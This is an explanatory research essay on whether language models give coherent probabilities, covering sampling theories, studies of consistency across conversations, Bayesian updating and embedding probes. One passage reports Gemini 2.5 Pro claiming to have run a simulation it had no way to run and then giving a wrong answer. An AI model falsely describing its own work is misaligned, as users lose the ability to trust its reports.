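Replacing the mode with the mean looks like a technical detail, but it can create the whole pull. The Bayesian sampler's answer, (x + β)/(N + 2β), is the mean of a Beta(x + β, N − x + β) distribution. If both of the distribution's numbers are above 1, its mode is

mode = (x + β − 1) / (N + 2β − 2)

The mean adds β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses, but the mode adds only β − 1 of each. The table gives both estimates for two rainy days in eight, a raw frequency of 25%.

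| Prior strength | Mean | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.27 | 27% | 19% |
| β = 1 | 30% | 25% |
| β = 2 | 33% | 30% |

With β = 1, the most probable answer is the raw frequency, with no pull toward 50%. With β = 0.27, the value that fitted everyday probability phrases, the most probable answer is farther from 50% than the raw frequency. For β up to 1, the sampler's maximum, the argument therefore implies a pull toward 50% at temperature 1, where repeated answers average out to the mean, and either no pull or the opposite at temperature 0. With N = 8 and β = 1, for example, Z3 would average 0.10 at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0. Separate results for the two temperatures would test this directly.

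The argument also doesn't say where the prior is centered. Zhu and Griffiths add a prior centered on 0.5 when they explain the Bayesian sampler, but nothing about next-word prediction requires it. Suppose the prior instead has a mean of 0.1, because most events that people ask about don't happen, and carries the weight of two imaginary days. With N = 8 the average answer is

(8p + 0.2) / 10 = 0.8p + 0.02

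Z1 and Z2 are still zero, Z3 to Z6 are 0.02, and Z7 and Z8 are 0.04. The deviations are smaller but have the same proportions, so we can't tell from the pattern where the prior is centered. We could tell from questions about complementary events, because the average answers for "rainy" and "not rainy" would add up to 0.84 with this prior and to 1 with a symmetric one. But none of the six questions in Zhu and Griffiths's experiment is the complement of another.

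Some evidence suggests that models' default preferences aren't neutral. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet. No shift was more plausible than any other. They averaged each model's log probabilities over many strings to estimate its preferences without evidence. Each model favored some shifts over others, and the preferences differed between models. The task didn't involve the probability of events, so it doesn't show whether models' priors about such probabilities center on 0.5. The researchers stress that they use Bayesian inference to summarize a model's behavior and don't assume that the model performs it.

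The argument gives a different reason for the inverted U as well. A person's answers vary because she recalls different days each time. A model that receives the same question computes the same belief each time, and its answers at temperature 1 are draws from that belief. If the belief is Beta(x + β, N − x + β), their variance is

variance = E(1 − E) / (N + 2β + 1)

This curve also peaks at 50%, but the prior doesn't lower it by a fixed amount as it does the curve for people. Suppose an event never happens, N = 8 and β = 1. A person who follows the Bayesian sampler always answers 10%, while the model's answers average 10% with a standard deviation of 9 points. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted the models' curves with the human formula, in which variation reaches zero before the ends of the scale. A model whose answers followed the human formula near the ends would resemble people more closely,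 but it wouldn't fit the argument from next-word prediction.

### Reasoning paths

Zhu and Griffiths told their models to answer with only the number, so the models couldn't write down any considerations first. A language model can therefore show the human pattern without sampling considerations.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers is closer to Zaller and Feldman's survey respondent. It draws each word partly at random, and what it has already written affects what it is likely to write next. A model that starts with winter storms will probably go on to discuss storms and answer accordingly, but in another run it may start with dry summers. As with the teacher who thought about schools in May and bloated government in June, the remarks in one run may all follow from the same starting point rather than being independent.

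Suppose half of a model's reasoning paths lead to answers around 50% and half to answers around 30%, and that drawing the final number adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we draw ten numbers after the same written reasoning, their average will be about 10 points off the overall average of 40%, because all ten share a path. The average of ten fresh runs will typically be about 3.5 points off. So repeating only the last step would make the model seem far more certain than it is.

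In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let a model write initial reasoning and then questioned several copies that shared it. By comparing the copies' beliefs, they found that beliefs change meaningfully over the course of reasoning.

Researchers often ask a model to solve the same problem many times and choose the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, analyze how well the share of paths that reach an answer measures whether it is correct. If a randomly drawn path reaches the answer with probability p, and n paths are drawn, then

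expected squared error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first term is the variance of a person's raw frequency when she recalls n days. With p = 0.6 and n = 5 it is 0.048. The second term is 0.16 if the answer is correct, and it stays the same however many paths the model draws. More paths show more precisely how often the model gives an answer, but not whether the answer is right.

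Zhou and colleagues also use the probability of each sampled path, which a program can look up, whereas a person can't know the exact chance that a particular rainy day would come to mind. Their method drops very improbable paths, then adds up the probabilities of the different paths that reach an answer. On four sets of mathematics problems, it needed at most half as many paths as self-consistency to perform equally well.

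The share of paths that end in "yes" can differ from the model's probability that the answer is yes. If each path weighs several considerations and follows the majority, the share will be more lopsided than the considerations themselves, as it was in the survey answers of the woman with the 60/40 mix.

### Can a model that samples its answers be rational?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) argues that a next-word predictor can't give coherent probabilities if it is sufficiently uncertain about them. He assumes semantic coherence, meaning that the model's answers to different questions reflect a single underlying view. In his example, events A and B can't both happen, and the model is undecided among three coherent opinions.

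| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second opinion | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third opinion | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

At temperature 0, the model answers 30% for A and 40% for B, because the first opinion has the most weight. For "A or B" it answers 30%, because the other two opinions both give that number and together outweigh the first. If it trades $100 bets at these prices, it pays $70 for the two separate bets and receives $30 for the combined one, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could answer with the weighted averages, which are coherent.

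Goldstein points out that drawing answers at random makes the incoherence worse. In his example, three separately drawn answers add up correctly only about 17% of the time. But averaging many draws for each question gives 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent because the first two sum to the third. He is therefore describing a model with coherent probabilities and a readout that makes its answers incoherent, which is very close to what the sampling theorists claim about people.

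Goldstein's mechanism predicts deviations at temperature 0 that average out at temperature 1, whereas the argument from next-word prediction, with β = 1, predicts the reverse. At temperature 0, choosing the most probable answer could cause some of the incoherence. But if the average answers of Zhu and Griffiths's models still deviate at temperature 1, Goldstein's mechanism can't explain the deviation. The models' distributions for related questions must already conflict, which means semantic coherence fails.

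Goldstein considers three ways a model could avoid incoherence. If all the questions come up in one conversation, it can make later answers consistent with earlier ones, but a new conversation may produce a different set of opinions. It could also put almost all its probability on one answer, or adjust its answers to "A or B" to match what it would write about A and B. He expects training to work against the last two, because text written by people contains varied opinions, and a model that didn't reflect this variety would predict the text less well.

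The third possibility is that the model's beliefs lie in its token probabilities or deeper in the network, rather than in what it writes. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues, for example, propose asking the model whether A is true and measuring how much probability it gives to affirmative answers compared with negative ones. Goldstein objects that beliefs should combine with desires to produce actions, while a language model simply writes what its token probabilities favor. He also rejects the idea that such a model is rational apart from noise, because its errors follow a known rule.

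That last objection seems weak, because in the sampling models the variation in people's answers also follows a rule, p(1 − p)/N, and is still noise around a stable value. The description's usefulness depends on what it can predict, which Smolin and Wilder tested. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

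For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. This is good evidence that capable models act on something like a stable belief about each case. It doesn't show that their beliefs about "rainy" and "rainy and cold" are consistent with each other, because the method infers each belief separately. The method also defines the scale of belief by the model's stated probabilities, so it wouldn't detect a pull towards 50% in all of those answers.

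Researchers can avoid the random draw by using the model's output probabilities directly. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a method that calculates the average confidence a model would state from the probabilities it gives each digit. In Goldstein's example, such an average would recover the coherent numbers in the bottom row.

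Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, read a model's exact probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, then had it answer the same question repeatedly in one context, with its earlier answers in view. A stable belief shouldn't change on average as answers accumulate. The belief of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers it had already given to the plain question removed most of the shift.

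The settled distribution, which Kim and colleagues treat as the model's true belief, may be partly a product of the procedure. On one set of common-sense questions, the model chose the right option 78% of the time when asked directly. The distributions from repeated answering without the five earlier answers were right only 50% of the time, and including those answers raised accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues also note that a belief that doesn't drift isn't necessarily Bayesian or accurate. It may also be incoherent with the model's other beliefs, because the test looks at one question at a time. A model could pass it while giving "rainy and cold" a higher probability than "rainy".

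## Does a language model's incoherence average out when it is asked again?

To find out whether averaging removes incoherence, a researcher has to ask a model several related questions, each more than once. In October 2026, Potash did this with seven current models that reason before they answer. He tested the law of total probability, the rule behind the identity for icy and frosty days, in which an event's overall probability is a weighted average of its conditional ones. In the weather example, half of all days are cold, 60% of the cold days are rainy and 20% of the others are rainy, so

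P(rainy) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

Potash chose this rule because of Scientist AI, a design from the AI safety organisation LawZero for a system that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. The system could answer a question directly or average over possible explanations of the evidence, and its answers are dependable only if both methods give the same probability.

### Two routes to one probability

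In one of Potash's items, three invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model has to infer from short track records which kind each source is. Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that one source, the Gazette, is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers are 0.258 for careful, 0.742 for careless, and 0.114 and 0.374 for closure. Combining them gives

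0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

which is also the correct direct answer. Each of the five questions went to the model in a separate call.

Potash calls the difference between the direct answer and the combined one the residual, and measures it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. A residual of 0.26 is about the difference between 50% and 56%, or between 10% and 13%.

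The other items cover the diagnosis of a faulty pump, the battery tables described earlier, and chains of claims. A chain is true only if all its parts are. For example, one chain might claim that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that this author writes about the Cold War. Potash used a language model to replace the names in real claims with invented ones, so that the tested models couldn't answer from memory. Most kinds of item have one version that gives every number and another that uses words like "usually".

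### Separating noise from persistence

Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings. The idea is that each instance (one item and one way of splitting it into cases) has a true residual μ, and each wording adds a random error to it. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are an instance's three residuals, the estimates are

noise² = average over instances of the variance of r₁, r₂, r₃

persistent² = average over instances of (mean of r₁, r₂, r₃)² − noise²/3

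The subtraction is needed because the mean of three noisy numbers still contains a third of the noise variance. Suppose every instance had residuals of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Their variance is 0.09, so the noise is 0.3. The squared mean is 0.04, and subtracting a third of the variance, 0.03, leaves 0.01. The persistent residual is the square root of that, 0.1. With residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the noise would be 0.1 and the persistent residual about 0.5.

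The table gives Potash's estimates in log-odds. The last two columns are calculated from them as √(persistent² + noise²/k), where k is the number of wordings averaged.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Noise | Typical gap, 1 wording | Typical gap, 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
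| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The mean residuals are smaller than the typical gaps for two reasons. They average absolute values, while the other columns use squares, which give more weight to large errors. They also cover all 90 items with a latent condition, while the other columns cover only the 83 instances that Potash asked in three wordings.

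GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent part is 0.28 and GLM's is 0.11. Potash concludes that averaging would remove most of GLM's incoherence and leave much of Gemini's. The estimates fit this conclusion, but the two intervals overlap a lot, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. There is better evidence that four models (Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, barely, GPT) have some incoherence that averaging over these wordings would not remove.

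Averaging would still help every model, some of them greatly. Even for Gemini, about three quarters of the squared gap comes from noise. DeepSeek would benefit least, because it matches its own decomposition almost exactly on most items and is consistently wrong on a few.

The study has one author and a small sample. Potash asked each wording only once, so the study's measure of noise includes both the randomness in a model's answers and any lasting effect of the phrase "How likely is it that". All three wordings also come with the same records in the same layout, so a bias that depends on the layout would look persistent even if rearranging the records would remove it.

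### Where the persistent part sits

Models were nearly coherent on items that gave every number about a single hidden condition, because these are calculations. Chained claims were much harder. When the chained claims described the evidence only in words, the mean residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The same two models had mean residuals of 0.08 and 0.11 on verbal items about pump faults, so vague words alone don't explain the difficulty.

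The persistent errors are mostly specific to each item. Haiku's direct answers are higher than its decompositions by 0.14 on average, DeepSeek's are higher by 0.08, and Gemini's are lower by 0.11. But for every model except GLM, this average difference accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual. Potash infers that no fixed correction could remove the errors, and that they come from each model's training and not from a heuristic the models share.

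Longer reasoning didn't come with more coherent answers. GPT and Opus wrote 400 to 500 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. Because these models come from different companies, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The amount of reasoning a wording drew was nearly uncorrelated with the coherence of the answers (correlations between −0.08 and 0.13).

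Instances with a large residual tended to have inaccurate direct answers (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Potash notes that this is partly arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual doesn't show which one is wrong. When the two answers clearly disagreed, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

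### What would one shared correction predict?

Potash doesn't compare his results with the sampling models, but the Bayesian sampler's formula makes a prediction for his test. The following calculation is not in his paper or in Zhu and colleagues' work. Suppose a model's latent probabilities are coherent and each average answer is (1 − 2d)p + d, with the same d = β/(N + 2β) for every question, including conditional ones. Let q be the probability of the first of two latent states, and let c₁ and c₂ be the probabilities of X in each. Because the answers come from separate calls, their errors are independent, and the average of a product is the product of the averages. The average decomposition is therefore

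[(1 − 2d)q + d] × [(1 − 2d)c₁ + d] + [(1 − 2d)(1 − q) + d] × [(1 − 2d)c₂ + d]

Multiplying this out gives

(1 − 2d)² P(X) + d(1 − 2d)(1 + c₁ + c₂) + 2d²

The average direct answer is (1 − 2d)P(X) + d. Subtracting the decomposition leaves

direct − decomposition = 2d(1 − 2d) × [P(X) − (c₁ + c₂)/2]

The bracket compares the true probability with the plain average of the two conditionals. These differ when one latent state is more likely than the other, because the prior pulls the two states' weights toward equality. For the textile plant, P(X) is 0.307 and the plain average is 0.244. With d = 0.1, the direct answer averages 0.346 and the decomposition averages 0.335, a gap of 0.01, or about 0.045 in log-odds.

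If the Gazette had been careful with probability 0.742 instead of 0.258, the gap would have been −0.01. So the same pull on every answer produces residuals that change sign from item to item. The latent probabilities cancel in the eight probability identities, leaving a constant, but they don't cancel here because two answers are multiplied together. Item-specific residuals therefore neither refute the Bayesian sampler nor show that a single correction would fail. Undoing the pull on each averaged answer before combining them would eliminate these gaps.

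The size of the residuals is a bigger problem for the sampler. A gap of 0.045 is far below the persistent residuals of 0.27 to 0.35 that Potash found for DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. With d = 0.1, even an item whose latent state is 90% likely and determines the answer would give a gap of only about 0.39, and few items are that extreme. A larger d raises this to at most about 0.45. Potash computed the true probabilities for every item, so he could check whether each model's residuals rise and fall with the bracket.

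Chained claims could produce larger gaps. In one example, the linking claim has a probability of 0.487, and the whole statement has a probability of 0.939 if the link is true. If the link is false, the statement can't be true, which a model can work out by logic. Suppose it answers exactly 0 to that question and is pulled towards 50% on the others, with d = 0.1. Its direct answer then averages 0.47 and its decomposition 0.42, a gap of +0.20 in log-odds. This is close to Haiku's average lean on chained claims that gave every number (+0.22) and DeepSeek's on those that used words (+0.19). The match may be a coincidence, because it rests on one example and a convenient value of d. This explanation also can't account for Gemini's lean of −0.32 on the chained claims that used words.

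Items with three latent states offer another test. The three average answers should add up to

(1 − 2d) × 1 + 3d = 1 + d

so with d = 0.1 a model's probabilities for the three pump faults should total 1.10. With two states, the sampler predicts a total of exactly 1. Potash reports that the median total was within 0.02 of 1 for every model, but this can't settle the matter, because he pooled the two kinds of item. Only 25 of the 130 instances have three states. All 25 could have totals of 1.10 and the median would hardly move.

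The residuals on the pump items are more informative. For three states with an average conditional of m, the same algebra gives

direct − decomposition = d(1 − 2d) × [2P(X) − 3m] − d²

If P(X) and m are both 0.4 and d = 0.1, the direct answer averages 0.42 and the decomposition 0.46, a residual of −0.17. For other probabilities between 0.1 and 0.6, the residual ranges from about −0.12 to −0.24. But on the 20 pump items described in words, six of the seven models had mean absolute residuals of only 0.04 to 0.11, including noise. A shared d of 0.1 looks too large for these six, assuming that the most probable fault isn't usually the one most likely to cause a failure.

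### Asking again in the same words

A model can also give the same incoherent answers every time. Andrews and Sarkar showed models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every combination of ranges, 14 events in all. For most of their experiments they used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and put each question in a separate session.

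They repeated the whole set five times at temperature 1, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds. Averaging the rounds therefore reduced the incoherence only modestly. Sampling can't explain the incoherence, because answers this stable fail the scatter test. The incoherence was also small before averaging. On average, moving each of the 14 answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made them coherent, compared with 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model they tested.

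Andrews and Sarkar added a note to the prompt from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes increased incoherence, and the largest increases came from a stated gut feeling of 70% and from expressions of optimism. GPT-OSS-120B's answers barely vary when it is asked the same question again in the same context, but they vary a good deal when the context changes. The variation across contexts need not average out, because an optimistic note could push many answers in the same direction.

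### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' answers to forecasting questions asked in separate conversations with their answers to the same questions asked in one conversation. The questions covered politics, markets and technology, and tested three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, a harder target can't be more probable than an easier one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Each rule had ten scenarios, and the models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

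When models answered related questions in separate conversations, their probabilities broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an 88% chance of no blockade. When the questions were in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

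Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models know the rules of probability but have no persistent representation that different conversations share. The high rate of violations in separate conversations is weak evidence for this, because they counted any deviation, however small, and report no averages over repeated answers. Suppose a model is perfectly coherent on average and answers one question with 40% with probability 0.4, 35% or 45% with probability 0.2 each, and 30% or 50% with probability 0.1 each. Two separate answers would differ 74% of the time, so the model would break the rule about two descriptions in 74% of scenarios, and the rule about negations equally often. The temperature was 0.7, so some scatter of this kind is likely.

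Some of the published examples are too far apart for such mild noise to explain, but the researchers chose them as illustrations. People who sample from a lasting store of memories also contradict themselves, so a model's disagreement with itself across conversations doesn't show that those conversations share nothing.

The low rate within one conversation may also arise because a model can fit its later answers to earlier ones, as Goldstein pointed out. After writing 35% for a blockade, it can subtract and write 65% for no blockade, which takes knowledge of the rule but no stable belief about Taiwan. Filbry and colleagues acknowledge that access to earlier judgments seems to be enough to produce consistency. They then treat the answers as coming from a coherent distribution within the conversation, which is reasonable for their purposes, but that distribution may exist only because the first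 answer fixed it.

Other results, such as the drift Kim and colleagues measured, make this kind of adjustment plausible. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models gave different probabilities when asked for likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis) before their other judgments, while the order didn't affect people's answers. Andrews and Sarkar's results fit both readings. Asking about an event together with its complement reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, pairing loosely related events increased it, and asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated it. The model may have formed one view of tomorrow's return and based all 14 answers on it, or it may have worked out four numbers and added them up as needed.

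Researchers could separate the two readings by planting a first answer. If they insert 60% for a blockade into the conversation as the model's own reply, and the model then gives 40% for no blockade when it would otherwise have given 65%, it is adjusting to the planted answer. Reversing the order of the questions would be a milder version of the same test, since the order shouldn't matter if the model has a settled belief.

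### Revising a probability when evidence arrives

Coherence also constrains how a probability should change with new evidence. One can ask a model for a prior, a likelihood and a revised probability, and check whether they obey Bayes' rule.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' revised probabilities were from those Bayes' rule requires, a distance they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen, Jörke and colleagues took the priors and likelihoods from the models themselves and used four fixed hypotheses. Some ways of having the model take in the evidence gave nearly Bayesian revisions, and others gave revisions that looked like a learned heuristic.

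The heuristic revisions often did better on the tasks the probabilities were meant for. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so exact calculation with it carries the errors forward. Similarly, in Potash's data, a model's own decomposition was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of instances. This may be partly because a decomposition multiplies several noisy answers. If noise were the only problem, averaging each component before multiplying would fix it, but neither result shows that it would.

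These gaps may shrink as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared models from five families, trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants, and found that larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more consistently. Samanta (2026), in *BayesBench*, found more mixed results in seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden cause from evidence, but they didn't reliably use that cause to predict the outcome that depended on it. Potash's chained claims require the same step.

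Written reasoning makes a large difference in some of these tasks. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins with known statistical properties, gave a model one measurement, and asked which of four proteins it came from. By Bayes' rule, the most likely protein had a probability of 96.7%. Gemma gave it 64.3% when answering immediately and 96.7% when it could reason first. On a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation, though it had no way to run one, and gave 85% to a protein whose probability was 26%. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 27%.

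This doesn't contradict Potash's finding that longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. All of his models reasoned before answering, so he tested only the effect of reasoning longer, while Filbry and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning. They also supplied every number needed for the calculation about each protein, and Potash's models were mostly coherent on items of that kind too.

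## Can a coherent probability be recovered from incoherent answers?

Every set of incoherent answers has a nearest coherent set, so anyone can make the answers coherent by adjusting them to match it. Saying that this recovers a probability is a stronger claim, because it implies that a coherent set existed before anyone asked the questions and that it influenced the answers.

The man's six answers about the weather show how the two can differ. The right-hand column of the table lists the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from his answers.

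| Event | Probability underneath | Stated answer | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Rainy or cold (or both) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Cold and not rainy | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Rainy and not cold | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Replacing his answers with the nearest coherent set takes no knowledge of how his readout distorts them. It removes about 80% of their squared error but doesn't recover the underlying probabilities. Moving every answer a quarter further from 0.5 does recover them, but only someone who knows how the readout distorts his answers could choose that correction.

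### Why repaired answers are more accurate

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derived the core principles of Bayesian reasoning from the norm that people should make their degrees of belief as accurate as possible. By a closely related theorem, for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is more accurate however things turn out. No coherent set can be beaten in this way. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) credits de Finetti with the first proof, published in 1974.

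The usual measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many forecasts is called the Brier score. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. These add up to 120%, so the nearest coherent answers are 10 points lower each, at 60% and 40%.

| | Rain | No rain | Total squared error if it rains | Total squared error if it doesn't |
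|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | 70% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Nearest coherent set | 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Each answer divided by their sum | 58% | 42% | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The nearest set is better by 0.02 in both cases. If we plot her two answers as a point, the coherent pairs form a straight line that includes both possible outcomes. Moving the point to the nearest place on the line brings it closer to everything on the line, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance falls by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The bottom row is also coherent, but it is slightly worse than her original answers if it rains, so not every coherent repair improves on them in both cases.

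The guarantee also covers only the total squared distance from the truth, so the repair can make an individual answer worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answers are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first answer wrong, although the total squared distance falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

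The nearest coherent set of probabilities depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If the woman says 99% for rain and 30% for no rain, minimizing the squared change to her answers gives 84.5% for rain. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Under that score, the coherent pair that guarantees the largest improvement is found by averaging the log-odds of rain implied by her two answers, which gives about 94%.

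We therefore can't infer what she believed from the theorem, because it holds for any numbers. Repairing six numbers drawn at random would also make them more accurate.

### Coherent people and accurate people

A separate question is whether people who give more coherent answers are also more accurate. Earlier studies had found no link. In 2022, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Philip Newall and colleagues asked poker novices, occasional players and experts to judge probabilities in poker and in an equivalent task using urns. According to the summary on the website of the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, coherence and accuracy were correlated, both between groups and across individuals.

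Their explanation is that people who draw more samples do better on both, because their answers scatter less. A study of people who all draw about the same number of samples could easily miss the link, because their scores would differ mostly by chance.

More samples can't correct an unrepresentative memory. Someone who mostly remembers bad weather will become more coherent as she recalls more days, but her answers will settle on the wrong number. The comparison between groups has another possible explanation, since poker experts may have learned the odds and the rules for combining them.

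### Looking inside a model

Researchers can look for a coherent probability in a language model's internal state before it writes an answer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, did this with questions about dice, where the true probabilities are known. A model represents each word piece it reads as a long list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers took the last embedding for questions such as how likely a six-sided die is to land on 5, and for the complementary question about rolling anything other than a 5.

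They trained two small networks on 1,728 such pairs, without using the true probabilities or the model's own answers. An encoder compressed each embedding into ten numbers, and a decoder turned those numbers back into an embedding. Training alternated between two tasks. In one, the decoder had to reproduce the original embedding. In the other, the researchers flipped the sign of only the first number, and the decoder had to produce the embedding of the complementary question.

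To do well at both tasks, the first number has to carry whatever differs between an event and its complement. The other nine can carry what the two questions share, such as the number of rolls. Log-odds change sign in just this way, because if an event has log-odds of 1, its complement has log-odds of −1. The researchers therefore read the first number, z, as log-odds:

recovered probability = e^z / (1 + e^z)

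If the encoder gave exactly z for one question and −z for the other, the two probabilities would add up to 1. But it handles each question separately, so in practice their sum is only close to 1.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9b, a small model from Google, on 480 questions with combinations of dice that weren't in the training set. Incoherence is the average distance of a pair's sum from 1.

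| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with the truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, each pair divided by its sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-flipping task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities are much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. The differences in error between the first three rows could be due to chance. Dividing each answer by the sum of its pair is simpler and gives even more coherent numbers. The remaining incoherence of 0.002 is 1/480, which is what one pair would contribute if the model had answered 0 to both questions.

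Subtracting half of the excess from each answer would probably have been more accurate than all of these. The accuracy theorem guarantees a lower error, and the published confidence interval for the incoherence implies a drop from 0.093 to about 0.078. Asking the model about both events in one prompt, and letting it reason first, reduced the incoherence to almost zero and the error to 0.07.

The linear probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, was trained on the true probabilities. It was nearly perfect on the training questions but useless on new ones. This result may be only weak evidence about what the model represents, because each embedding has 3,584 numbers, more than the 3,456 training questions, so a weighted sum could fit almost any set of training probabilities.

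The method recovered some information about the true probabilities, since a number trained without any probabilities correlated at 0.73 with them on new questions. But the sign flip can't determine their exact values. 60% and 40% add up to 1, and so do 90% and 10%, so the scale of the recovered probabilities depends on settings that the researchers chose.

The sign flip doesn't even determine which event is the likely one. When the researchers used embeddings from earlier layers, the recovered probabilities were still coherent but correlated negatively with the truth. At layer 10, the earliest they tried, the correlation was −0.47, even though incoherence on the training questions was only 0.014, lower than at any later layer. Coherence imposed by training is therefore weak evidence that the network held a coherent belief.

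The researchers also sampled Gemma's stated answers at temperature 1, so some of the 0.137 is probably random scatter, which averaging would remove. They repeated the experiment on the training questions with a small Llama model, and again the recovered probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones (0.07 against 0.24) but less accurate.

### How far do answers have to move?

The distance to the nearest coherent set is also a useful measure of incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar define it by the largest change that any single answer needs, and they prove that this equals the profit a trader can guarantee per dollar of bets. In one of their examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A trader who buys a third of a one-dollar bet on each range and sells a third of a bet on the combination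 makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. Raising each of the first two answers by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

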